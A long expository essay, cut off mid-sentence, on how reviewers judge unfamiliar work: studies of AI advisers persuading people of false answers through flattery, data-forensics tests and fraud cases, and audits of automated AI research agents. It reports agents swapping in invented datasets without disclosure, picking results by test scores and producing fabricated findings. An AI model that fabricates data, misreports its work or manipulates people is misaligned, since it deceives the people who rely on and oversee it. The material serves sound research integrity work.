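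To see when truth helped, Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from the experiments in which the model's record did not determine whether it was right. Models persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with them when arguing for a true answer and 71% when arguing for a false one. In a fitted statistical model, this advantage grew from about one percentage point for people who began 50% confident to 17 points for those who began 90% confident. Most of it came from people who had been right at the start, who were harder to persuade the more confident they were.

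Reviewers facing an unfamiliar solution seldom have a confident, correct belief to compare it with, so they will usually lack this protection. Confidence is also a poor sign of being right. On these deliberately difficult questions, participants were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. People who said they knew more about a subject were no better at resisting persuasion. People who scored higher for enjoying effortful thinking were slightly better at it, by about four percentage points per standard deviation.

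The researchers used GPT-5.5 to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, after checking that its labels agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with each other. Flattery was the tactic most clearly associated with success. The odds of persuasion were about 1.5 times as high when a model flattered the participant, and about 2.5 times as high when it did so in its first message. The study did not assign flattery at random, so the association may partly arise because models flattered participants who were already starting to agree. Flattery was not among the tactics that differed between true and false answers, so it appears to sway people without giving them any information about whether an answer is true.

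The odds that a model would use mathematics were about 2.6 times as high when it defended a true answer as when it defended a false one, and remarks such as "I get why you'd think that" were more common when the answer was false. A reviewer could not rely on either difference for long, because an author who knew about them could easily add equations and leave out the remarks.

Models occasionally conceded, which was a much stronger sign that their answer was false. They did so in 8% of the conversations in which they defended a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. Almost half of the concessions came from a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The model had to argue that the starter would reach half its tenth-day size on day five, but a participant could show with simple arithmetic that the answer is day nine. GPT-5 never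 conceded in 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had removed the two questions that produced the most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of its false cases on the remaining questions. Reviewers therefore may not be able to rely on newer models to admit errors.

### The feeling of clarity

Conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, although participants could have taken five. They had no financial reason to continue, and they may have felt that they understood. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that this feeling often leads people to stop investigating too soon.

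Nobody has time to get to the bottom of every question, so people need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough. Nguyen suggests that they use their own feelings of confusion and clarity, continuing while a matter confuses them and stopping when it seems clear. The feeling of clarity can be wrong, and checking their understanding would take the long investigation that the shortcut is meant to avoid. Anyone who can produce that feeling can therefore get people to stop before they find the flaws.

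Nguyen explains how someone might do this by considering what real understanding is like. People who understand a subject see how its facts connect, classify new cases easily and can explain it to others. A manipulator can design ideas that give people the same experiences. The manipulator can leave out awkward facts that an honest author would have to accommodate. The ideas do not have to survive close examination, as long as they make people feel that it is unnecessary. A conspiracy theory can do this by attributing all criticism to the conspirators, so that it easily explains each new objection.

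The same thing can happen without a manipulator. At a university where Nguyen once taught, staff entered students' test results into a database that linked them to official learning outcomes. Good marks on a multiple-choice test of critical thinking could count as evidence that a class was teaching writing and moral reflection. The database then used the results as evidence that the department, and finally the university, was achieving its aims. Every link was easy to follow, and users could produce justifications quickly. But the conclusion could be hollow, because a multiple-choice test provides little evidence of whether students can write.

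Nguyen's remedy is to become suspicious of ideas that seem too clear and satisfying. The best objection is that clarity is often a sign of truth, so a reviewer who followed this advice could reject correct work because its author had explained it well. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, whom Nguyen cites, calculated that how easily people take in a statement is a good guide to its truth when they encounter more true statements than false ones. In *The dark side of clarity*, Nie (2024) notes that philosophers have mostly discussed cases where a claim seems clearly true and this may give some justification for believing it, though Nie argues that such experiences can also do harm. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, training a model to write solutions that were easier to check made people more accurate at checking them.

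This objection is persuasive against treating clarity as a warning sign, which would make sense only if wrong solutions felt clear more often than correct ones. Nguyen gives no evidence that they do. The objection is less persuasive as a defence of stopping when things feel clear, because Reber and Unkelbach's condition does not hold when most unfamiliar plans are wrong. Clarity, like good prose, is no evidence either way if an author can give it to every plan, so it is no reason to distrust a plan or to stop checking it. Nguyen calls the claim about how people decide to stop a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

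### Which cues carry information

The experiments on lies and on AI advisers measured very different things, but likelihood ratios put their results on the same scale.

| Signal | Frequency with true claims | Frequency with false claims | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person believes the speaker (Bond and DePaulo) | 61% | 53% | 1.2 |
| A language model persuades someone who disagreed (Jones and colleagues) | 81% | 71% | 1.1 |
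| A language model does not concede (Jones and colleagues) | 99.9% | 92% | 1.1 |
| An interviewer gives the account at least six out of ten for detail (Verschuere and colleagues) | 91% | 33% | 2.7 |
| A human adviser's argument contains no false statement (Jones and colleagues) | 65% | 12% | 5 |
| GPT-5's argument contains no false statement (Jones and colleagues) | 95% | 4% | 24 |

Being convinced by a speaker or an AI adviser is almost no evidence that they are right. A model's refusal to concede is no better, though a concession would be strong evidence of error. Detail is useful evidence when it is hard to invent. The most informative signal by far is whether the individual statements in an argument are true, which a reviewer can learn only by checking them.

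The last two ratios are higher than a reviewer could expect in practice. They assume that someone finds every false statement, and they come from advisers who were told to defend a particular answer. An honest author who has made one subtle mistake would leave fewer false statements to find.

A false statement also does not prove that the conclusion is wrong. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a true answer. GPT-5 did so in about 5%, often on a question comparing the smoothness of a billiard ball with that of an Earth shrunk to the same size. It repeatedly gave Mount Everest's height at that scale as about 0.15 millimetres, when the correct figure is about 0.04. A reviewer who finds such an error should check whether the conclusion depends on it before rejecting the argument.

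## Inconsistencies that invented results leave behind

A reviewer can sometimes show that a report is wrong just by comparing its numbers with one another, which takes less time than checking its statements against outside sources. Real measurements are arithmetically consistent, vary from sample to sample and contain noise that does not repeat. Someone who invents results has to imitate all of these features, including some they may not know about.

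Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, describe an experiment in which people invented data for the Stroop task, a test in which colour words appear in mismatched ink. The correlations between variables varied far more in the invented data sets than in genuine ones. The inventors had probably thought more about the averages they wanted than about how the variables should relate to each other.

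### Averages that cannot occur

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), devised by Nick Brown and James Heathers, checks whether a reported mean is arithmetically possible. Suppose 20 people each give a whole-number rating and a paper reports an average of 3.48. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings averages 3.48.

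More generally, a mean $M$ printed to two decimal places stands for any value from $M - 0.005$ up to $M + 0.005$. Multiplying by the number of people, $N$, gives the range in which the total must lie:

$$N(M - 0.005) \le \text{total} < N(M + 0.005)$$

The mean fails if this range contains no whole number, as in the example, where it runs from 69.5 to 69.7. With 100 people or more, the range is at least one unit wide, so every mean passes.

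With 20 people, a mean can take only 20 of every 100 two-decimal values, so someone who invents a mean without checking the arithmetic will pass about one time in five. If correct means always passed, a pass would be 5 times as likely for a correct mean as for an invented one. With 80 people, it would be only 1.25 times as likely. Someone who invents the individual ratings and has a computer average them will pass every time.

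Honest papers often contain impossible means. Brown and Heathers tested articles from psychology journals and found that about half contained at least one, and 20% contained more than one. Most of these were presumably slips, since only about 2% of scientists admit in anonymous surveys to misconduct such as fabricating data. Even if 2% of papers contained invented data and all of those had an impossible mean, they would make up only 4% of the papers with one. A single impossible mean is therefore a good reason to ask for a correction, but poor evidence of fraud.

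Reviewers can also apply the test wrongly. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) gives several examples. Ages may include fractions of a year, and missing answers change $N$. A mean printed as 3.4 may be 3.40 with the last zero dropped, which matters because 16 whole-number ratings can average 3.4 to one decimal place but not 3.40 to two.

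A dispute over whether men can smell women's sexual arousal involved this kind of mistake. A critic treated each participant's score as a single whole-number rating, so several reported means looked impossible. The researchers replied that each score averaged two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible. The mean in the example above would also be possible if the 20 people had given two ratings each, because a total of 139 would give 139/40 = 3.475, which rounds to 3.48.

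In a trial with 40 cancer patients in each group, the reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 both failed narrowly. The nearest possible values were 5.675 and 5.775, which should round up to 5.68 and 5.78. Cutting off the last digit instead of rounding would produce the printed numbers, so these two failures alone were weak evidence. The journal retracted the article after wider concerns about its data and $p$-values.

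A related method, SPRITE, searches for individual values that would produce a reported mean and standard deviation. Its developers applied it to a Cornell Food and Brand Lab study of how many carrots children aged three to five ate. The reconstruction implied that some had eaten 46 or more. Journals eventually retracted 15 of the lab's papers after investigators found many other inconsistencies. SPRITE shows only one possible set of values, and a person still has to judge whether it is believable.

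### Digits and spreads

In many large collections of numbers, such as the populations of towns, far more values begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share that begin with the digit $a$:

$$F(a) = \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{a+1}{a}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and 4.6% begin with 9. For example, a town growing at a steady percentage rate must double to get from 1,000 people to 2,000 but grow by only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so its population begins with 1 for much longer than with 9. Someone who invents populations and spreads the first digits evenly will produce too few 1s.

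The test needs at least 250 values that span several powers of ten and have not been heavily rounded. Crone and Green point out that psychology data rarely qualify. Adults' heights in centimetres nearly all begin with 1, so a table of real measurements would fail.

Other tests detect data that vary too little. A standard deviation measures how much individual values differ, but it is an estimate that changes from sample to sample. With 20 people in each group and bell-shaped data, it typically differs from the true value by about 16%. Several groups with nearly identical standard deviations are therefore suspicious, even if their means look reasonable.

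Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, turned this into a test. A computer repeatedly draws random groups of the same sizes as those in the paper, calculates their standard deviations and records how similar they are. The reviewer then counts how often the simulated values were at least as similar as the reported ones. This happened in about 15 of 100,000 simulations for a paper by the psychologist Lawrence Sanna on whether physical height makes people more helpful, and in about 21 of 100,000 for one by Dirk Smeesters, another psychologist. Sanna left his post, and journals retracted five of his papers. Smeesters admitted leaving out data to reach statistical significance and resigned after a university inquiry. He said the original data had been lost with a home computer.

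By chance, about two in 10,000 honest papers would look as suspicious as Smeesters's on this test. A table that repeated one pooled standard deviation for every group would also fail, even if its data were real. Crone and Green found no published uses of the test beyond Simonsohn's, so nobody knows how often it would flag honest work in practice.

### The same noise in different experiments

Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, and his coauthors began reporting that organic materials could act as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Journals including *Nature* and *Science* accepted the papers. Other groups could not reproduce the results, but that might have been because the technique was difficult. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that Bell Labs managers heard of problems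 with the work in autumn 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping.

The evidence that changed their minds could be assessed without any theory of superconductivity. Some of Schön's colleagues noticed that a graph in *Nature* closely resembled one in *Science*, although the two described transistors made from slightly different materials. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) notes that the noise at both ends of the curves matched "down to each supposedly random wiggle".

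Independent noise would almost never match this closely. If the noise at each point follows a bell curve, two separate measurements of that point have about a 6% chance of agreeing to within a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The chance that 20 points in a row all agree that closely is about one in $10^{25}$.

Such a number rules out coincidence but not a mix-up of files, and Schön said he had confused the figures. He published a corrected one. Paul McEuen of Cornell University then found the same noise in a third paper, about another material, and he and Lydia Sohn of Princeton found two more sets of matching curves. Each new match made an innocent mix-up harder to believe. Finding the matches required comparing papers, which a referee reading one manuscript would have had little reason to do.

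A five-member committee appointed by Bell Labs found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*). The committee recovered plotting data from early drafts. In a paper on superconductivity in the plastic polythiophene, two curves that supposedly showed different experimental conditions were identical except for a constant factor of 3.96 and a single point. The precision shown in a preprint on making insulating layers would have required 5,000 measurements. In another paper, Schön had plotted a formula in place of some of the data because, he told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better."

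The committee could not directly establish whether any of the claimed effects were real. Schön had deleted almost all his raw data, no working devices remained, and no coauthor had witnessed the most important results. He still said he had observed the effects. But the matching noise showed that the papers had misdescribed the published curves, which was enough to make the curves worthless as evidence.

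### Returns that were too smooth

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, told investors that he used a *split-strike conversion*. This meant buying shares in large US companies and options that limited the loss if the market fell, and paying for those options by selling others that gave away gains above a certain level. Such a portfolio should usually lose money when share prices fall, though less than the market does. In December 2008 Madoff confessed that his business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays investors their supposed profits with other investors' money.

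Harry Markopolos, who worked for a firm that had offered a similar product, explained in a 2001 submission to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) why Madoff's reported returns did not fit his stated strategy. Madoff reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the market fell in 26. In August 1998, when the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by 14.58%, he reported a gain of 0.30%. The correlation between his returns and the index was only 0.06, although he claimed to own shares that moved with it.

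Markopolos also compared the size of Madoff's strategy with the size of the options market. On one day in May 2000, all the outstanding contracts of the relevant kind on the Chicago exchange covered shares worth $7.9 billion for one side of the strategy and $9.5 billion for the other. He estimated that Madoff managed between $3 billion and $7 billion or more, so the hedging would have taken up at least a third of that market. Even a skilled trader could not have made trades too large for the exchange. Markopolos had no hard evidence of fraud, and he allowed that the returns might be real but come from another source, such as trading on advance knowledge of customers' orders.

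In *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, Bernard and Boyle (2009) later simulated the strategy with 215 months of market data and compared its returns with those of Fairfield Sentry, a fund that invested through Madoff. Volatility here means the standard deviation of the returns.

| | Average annual return | Annual volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% |
| Simulated split-strike conversion | 11.68% | 10.72% |
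| S&P 500 with dividends reinvested | 9.64% | 14.28% |

The average return looks ordinary, and only the smoothness of the returns reveals the fraud. Even the simulated return is too high, because more realistic option prices lowered it by about five percentage points a year. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* reports that traders and money managers were already questioning the consistency of the returns in 2001, though not necessarily their size. Funds that hold rarely traded assets can report smooth returns innocently, because nobody knows the current prices, but Madoff claimed to hold some of the most heavily traded shares in the world.

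The SEC received several versions of Markopolos's complaint and five other complaints about Madoff. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) gives the findings of the agency's inspector general. In three examinations and two investigations, staff never verified Madoff's trading with an independent third party. They caught him in contradictions but accepted his explanations. They once asked an industry regulator whether Madoff held any options on a particular date, learned that he held none, and took no further steps. *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* (Markopolos, 2009) gives a second-hand account of an investor who compared Madoff's trade tickets with the public record of options prices, found that none matched, and withdrew his money.

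Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured them. The examinations were weak evidence that his trades were real, because the examiners had not made the check that would have distinguished real trades from fictitious ones.

### Alarms that a true discovery can set off

Schön was accused, among other things, of reporting results that contradicted known physics. Dan Shechtman's quasicrystals, which were real, would have drawn the same objection. Tests for extreme effects have a similar weakness, because they compare a reported effect with others in the same literature, and a genuine breakthrough may be larger than any earlier effect or have nothing comparable. Researchers can instead run an experiment designed to produce the largest plausible effect and treat anything larger as suspicious, but they still have to know what is plausible.

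GRIM and comparisons of noise do not depend on whether a result was expected. Twenty whole-number ratings cannot average 3.48 in any study, and a correct discovery is no more likely than a routine result to share its noise with another experiment. Once reviewers of unfamiliar work have ruled out honest mistakes, they should therefore give failures of these checks more weight than a conflict with expectations.

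### Fraud on an industrial scale

Schön fabricated data without his coauthors' knowledge, but paper mills are businesses that mass-produce fake or worthless papers and sell authorship. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected paper mill papers in 20 years. The publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 papers after buying Hindawi.

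Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, found that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all scientific articles. At those rates, after six years there would be 16 times as many suspected articles and about 1.3 times as many articles overall. Part of the rise could reflect better detection, though they also note that experts think most paper-mill articles remain undiscovered.

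Paper mills, which mass-produce fraudulent articles, leave traces that may not show in a single article. Richardson and colleagues mapped 2,213 articles that readers had reported for sharing images with other articles. Articles that shared images tended to come from the same publishers in the same years, as one would expect if a mill had made them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213. Shared images are not always deliberate, though. An earlier survey of more than 20,000 articles found that 3.8% contained inappropriately duplicated images, and at least half of those showed signs of deliberate manipulation.

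Editors can leave a pattern too. At *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had unusual numbers of problem papers or links to other flagged editors. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. The method limits the expected share of false alarms in each set of flagged editors to 5%. Even so, the journal had retracted only about 6% of the articles that the 45 had handled, so an editor's name can justify a closer look at a paper but not its rejection.

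Organised sellers also adapt. The Academic Research and Development Association, a business that guarantees publication, listed 14 journals on its website in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. When Scopus, a major index of research, dropped a group of the listed journals, the business replaced them with others, a practice Richardson and colleagues call "journal hopping".

Crone and Green warn that fabricators could run the published tests themselves and adjust their numbers until everything passed. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, AI trained on open data can already generate results that meet the expected statistical standards but correspond to no experiment. Passing the tests is therefore weaker evidence of real data when the author is well informed than when the author is careless. Fabricators have more to get right when reviewers can see individual records, and the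 anaesthetist John Carlisle found false data far more often in trials when he had access to those records.

### Genuine data and wrong conclusions

*AI-Generated Scientific Papers* describes paper mills that take real figures from public databases, run a standard analysis and add an AI-written introduction and discussion. Since the data are real, the averages will be possible and the noise real, but the paper may still be hollow because nobody had a question worth answering or checked whether the analysis could answer it.

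Forensic tests also miss honest mistakes. OPERA's neutrino timings were genuine measurements made through a badly connected fibre, and their noise would have looked natural. Jonathon Crystal's rats behaved as he reported, but a simpler explanation fitted their behaviour. Forensic tests can show that numbers did not come from the process an author describes, but not that the process measured the right thing or that the conclusion follows from it. A proof contains no measurements, so these tests cannot detect a false step in one.

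## Reviewing the record of the work as well as the report

Real measurements and correct arithmetic can still support a wrong conclusion if the author decided what to report after seeing the results. Suppose one researcher tests an idea with a single planned analysis, while another tries twenty and writes up one that was statistically significant at the 5% level. Their reports can be identical, but the second result is much weaker evidence. If the analyses are independent and each has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the likelihood ratio is 16 for the planned analysis and about 1.6 for the one picked from twenty. The same problem arises when ten teams test an idea and readers hear only about a success. Analyses of the same data overlap, so selection would usually weaken the evidence less than this, but someone who sees only the report can't tell how much.

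The missing information is in the *record of the work*, which consists of the raw data, code, logs and intermediate results behind the report. A complete log would include the other nineteen analyses. The code would show which data the author used and whether the author had already looked at data reserved for a final test.

### Hidden choices in automated research

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, looked for such choices in two open-source AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both can take a machine-learning project from hypothesis to finished paper. The systems' language models might have memorised answers to a familiar problem, so the researchers invented a new one. Each item is a row of coloured shapes that a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red shape in fourth place, an even number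 of squares, and a triangle before the first circle. The systems had to develop a method for predicting whether the rule accepts a row, test the method and write a paper.

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. A program learns from the training data, its developers compare versions of it on the validation data, and they keep the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues tested for four faults that could make the final result misleading.

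One was choosing easy tests. The systems could pick four of 20 benchmarks (sets of test problems), which varied in difficulty. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, however hard they were. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty until the researchers showed it the best known score for each benchmark. After that, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level.

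To check for test data leakage, the researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the test answers at random. A system that had not seen those answers should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. They found no clear sign that either system had seen them, but The AI Scientist v2 reported at least 97% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with smaller or invented datasets, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory also replaced the supplied data in two runs. A reader who did not know about the reversed answers would have had no reason to think a score of 100% was impossible.

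The researchers also supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and made one look worse, to see whether the systems would report only the better-looking one. When one particular measure was listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one, even if the other gave a better score. The AI Scientist v2 often replaced both with measures of its own. Luo and colleagues attribute this to instability because they found no clear evidence of deliberate manipulation.

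The fourth fault, selection after the fact, was the clearest. Each system had a component that chose which of several candidate projects to pursue or report. The researchers gave it five candidates, then reversed the order of their test scores and left the training and validation scores alone, which should not have affected the choice. After the reversal, Agent Laboratory picked the candidate with the best training and validation scores 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate 49% of the time, though it had never done so before. Both components could see the test scores and favoured high ones, so a project could be chosen because of a lucky score without any intent to mislead. The paper would then present that score as if it came from a single final test.

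Luo and colleagues next asked a language model to audit a balanced set of faulty and clean projects for these faults. Some faults had occurred naturally, and the researchers had planted others by altering code or logs. In the first version, from September 2025, the model was right 51% of the time with only the paper and 74% with the logs and code as well. The October 2026 version adds a fifth fault, undisclosed changes to the data, and the corresponding figures are 53.7% and 81.5%.

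The later figures imply that a clean project was about 1.1 times as likely as a faulty one to pass an audit of the paper alone, and about 4 times as likely to pass an audit of the full record. If a project had a 20% chance of being clean before the audit, passing would raise that chance to 22% with the paper alone and to 50% with the full record.

These rates come from favourable conditions. The auditor had rules describing the fault it was looking for, and nobody had tried to hide the fault from it. Luo and colleagues warn that the method may not work on unfamiliar faults or ones that leave no trace in the logs.

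### People auditing automated papers

In a larger study, volunteers were asked to check papers' claims against the records of the work. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system, built by the company Analemma, that produced 166 papers about AI in 417 hours, at an average cost of about $1,120 each. The volunteers had each paper's code, logs and raw outputs, and wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers.

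Reviewers rated the papers on a scale from 0 to 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average rating was 3.17, and no rating was above 6. On separate four-point scales, reviewers scored the papers higher for presentation (2.46 on average) than for contribution (2.00).

Reviewers formally reported an integrity violation in 17% of reviews, affecting 39 papers. In the text of 44% of reviews, they described at least one problem of the kinds the audit covered. They described fabricated or unverifiable results in 21 reviews and a method or comparison that was not genuine in 22, and they usually recorded these as violations. The most common problem was faulty experimental design, such as an unfair comparison or leaving out unfavourable runs. It came up in 64 reviews, but reviewers recorded any violation in only 22 of those.

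The study cannot establish Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the audit reliably caught the most serious faults, because nobody knew how many faults the papers contained and no comparison group reviewed them without the records. Reviewers could have found some problems, including nonexistent references and contradictory numbers, without any logs. Two of the named reviewers had helped build the system. Reviewers also found methods that did not match the code, which is stronger evidence because they could not have discovered this from the paper alone.

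Tang and colleagues also scored the papers with an automated reviewer. Its average score was 5.00, compared with 3.23 for the human reviewers, but it rated only 1.8% of papers at 6 or above, while the human reviewers rated 11.4% that high. The 11.4% figure is unreliable, because 14 of the 16 papers that reached an average of 6 had only one human reviewer.

Problems that reviewers find also have to affect the decision. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the BadScientist experiment, some AI reviewers noted integrity concerns in fabricated papers and still gave them scores high enough for acceptance. A journal could prevent this by delaying its decision on a paper until someone has resolved any integrity concerns.

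### Patient records in medical trials

The largest reported gap between judging work with and without its records comes from medicine. In 2021 the anaesthetist John Carlisle published a study of 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* from 2017 to 2020. He had spreadsheets of individual patient data for 153 of the trials, and only the manuscripts, with their averages and other summaries, for the other 373.

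| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | Judged to contain false data | Judged too false to trust at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patient data | 153 | 44% | 26% |
| Manuscript only | 373 | 2% | 1% |

A spreadsheet can reveal faults that don't show in the averages. Someone who needs 100 patients but has only 50 might copy a block of rows and change a few entries. The averages would look normal and pass the GRIM test, but anyone who sorted the spreadsheet would easily see the repeated rows.

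Some of the gap must reflect how the journal chose which authors to ask for their data, since its requests depended partly on suspicion and on the country a trial came from. If this selection explained the whole gap, the editors would have had to obtain spreadsheets for 67 of the 73 trials with false data while requesting them for fewer than a third of all trials. If selection explained none of it, about 163 of the other 373 trials also contained false data, and Carlisle detected only 6. The published counts do not show how much of the gap selection explains. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the projects themselves and testing the auditor both with and without the records.

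Carlisle's verdicts were also his own judgments, with no independent ground truth to check them against, and he knew when he had a spreadsheet. His term "false" covered impossible values and incorrect calculations as well as fraud, so the 44% is not an estimate of how many authors cheated. But even if many of these cases were honest mistakes, a journal would want to know about them before publishing a trial that could affect how doctors treat patients.

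### Running the analysis again

A reviewer who has the data and code can check whether they produce the published result. The SCORE programme, whose replications with new data succeeded about half the time, also ran this check. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They obtained data for 24% of the papers, and both data and code for 20%. For some of the others, they could rebuild the data set from original sources such as public surveys.

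Miske and colleagues counted a result as precisely reproduced if every statistic they checked matched the published one, and as approximately reproduced if every statistic was within 15% of the original and any $p$-value within 0.05. In the published version, they report that 53.6% of 143 papers were precisely reproducible and 73.5% at least approximately. The accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly, breaks the results down by which materials the analysts had.

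| What the analysts had | Papers, approximately | Reproduced precisely | Reproduced at least approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| Original data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Data rebuilt from sources | 40 | 11% | 38% |

The low rates in the last row do not show that those papers contained more errors. Analysts who had to rebuild the data and write new code could easily depart from the original analysis at some undocumented step, so their failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against it. Failure with the original data and code is a much better reason to question a result, but even then the reviewer should ask the author first. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* covers 25 psychology articles whose data were public. At first, 16 had at least one number that was off by more than 10%. Six articles became reproducible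 once their authors helped, and the original conclusions did not appear to be affected in any of the 25. The main cause of the mismatches was unclear descriptions of the analysis.

The 88% may also be too high for papers whose authors shared nothing. A disproportionate share of the papers tested came from political science and economics, where journals are more likely to require data sharing.

Successfully reproducing a result shows that the published numbers came from applying the stated analysis to the data, but not whether the author tried other analyses first. The second researcher in the opening example could hand over the data and the code for one successful analysis, and a reviewer would reproduce the result perfectly.

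Another part of SCORE examined how much results depend on the choice of analysis. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts test it independently with the original data. Each analyst chose a method, and other researchers judged whether it was statistically appropriate. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original (in Cohen's $d$), and 57% gave one within 0.20. The analysts' conclusions varied less. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of reanalyses, found no effect or were inconclusive in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%.

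Outright reversals were therefore rare, but about a quarter of the reanalyses did not support the published claim. An author thus has ample opportunity to pick a favourable method, knowingly or not. The study does not show how often the original researchers did so, because an author who chose a method honestly would also disagree with some later analysts. A reviewer who has the data but no log of earlier attempts can estimate how much the conclusion depends on the method by trying a few other reasonable analyses. If the conclusion holds in nearly all of them, it matters much less whether the author picked the most favourable one.

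### Volume

Reviewers already have more reports than they can read closely. According to Liu and colleagues, the machine-learning conference ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026 and collected 76,139 reviews. Records of the work are far longer than reports. FARS processed about 130 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per paper. The record would not include all of them, and agents may read the same text many times, but nobody could check every step by hand.

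Luo and colleagues suggest having AI systems help with the audit. Reviewers can also check a random sample of results. Suppose 5 of a report's 100 results do not match the record. A reviewer who checks 10 at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one mismatch, and would need to check about 45 to have a 95% chance. Random checks are therefore best for finding widespread faults. If the conclusion depends on two or three results, the reviewer should trace those to the raw data first and use random checks for the rest.

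### Confidentiality

Some authors have good reasons not to publish a record. Patients may be identifiable from their data, and a company may not want to reveal its code. In SCORE's sample, 11 economics papers used data that their authors could not share for legal or ethical reasons. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* could report the errors it found in papers, but its ethics approval prevented it from revealing which authors had shared data.

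That study tried to replicate earlier work linking refusal to share data with statistical errors, and did not confirm the link. Unavailable data are also too common to be much of a warning sign, since the data were unavailable for about three quarters of the papers in SCORE's sample. But a reviewer who cannot see the record should not credit the work as if it had passed an audit. As a compromise, a trusted person can inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement and run the code where the data are stored, though other readers then have to rely on that person's competence and independence.

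### Incomplete and invented records

An author can also edit the record. Luo and colleagues planted some of their faults by changing code and logs, and a dishonest author could change them to hide a fault. An author might omit failed runs, submit a clean folder containing only a rerun of the successful analysis, or delete the raw data, as Jan Hendrik Schön did at Bell Labs. A gap in the record prevents the reviewer from confirming the result, but it does not prove fraud, because honest researchers also lose files.

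Inventing a complete record takes more work than inventing a few averages, and Carlisle's spreadsheets suggest that people often do it badly. A capable AI system might do it much better, for example by simulating patients with realistic variation or writing a plausible log of experiments it never ran. Reviewers who reward complete records would also encourage this kind of fabrication.

A record is more trustworthy if the author could not choose what went into it. Tang and colleagues note that an agent that both runs an experiment and reports on it can depart from the plan in ways that are hard to detect later. In FARS, separate software therefore gives the agent one task at a time, checks that its outputs are complete, and saves the results as soon as each task finishes. This makes it harder for the agent to tidy up the record after seeing how the project turned out. Outsiders still have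 to trust Analemma, which controls both the agent and the software that keeps the record.

Records held by someone else avoid that problem. The investor who checked Bernard Madoff's trade tickets compared them with public option prices, which Madoff could not change. When no such record exists, a reviewer can pick an experiment at random, rerun its code and compare the output with the log. The author should hand over the whole record before learning which experiment the reviewer picked, since otherwise only that one needs to be genuine.

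## Questioning, criticism and debate

A reviewer can question the author, or ask a critic to look for flaws in the work, to get evidence that neither the report nor the record contains. If the author and critic disagree, a reviewer who knows less than either has to decide whom to believe.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes the novice/2-expert problem, in which a novice must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice has no opinions about the subject worth relying on and can't become an expert in time. Goldman considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He had human experts in mind, and each source works differently when the expert is an AI system.

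A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but can watch how two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are weak evidence of expertise, because coaching can produce them. When the author is an AI, even a full set of answers tells a reviewer little, because a language model can write a plausible reply to almost any objection and, as Jones and colleagues found, rarely concedes.

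Agreement between experts is worth less than a head count suggests. If two experts, $X$ and $Y$, both accept a claim, the likelihood ratio is

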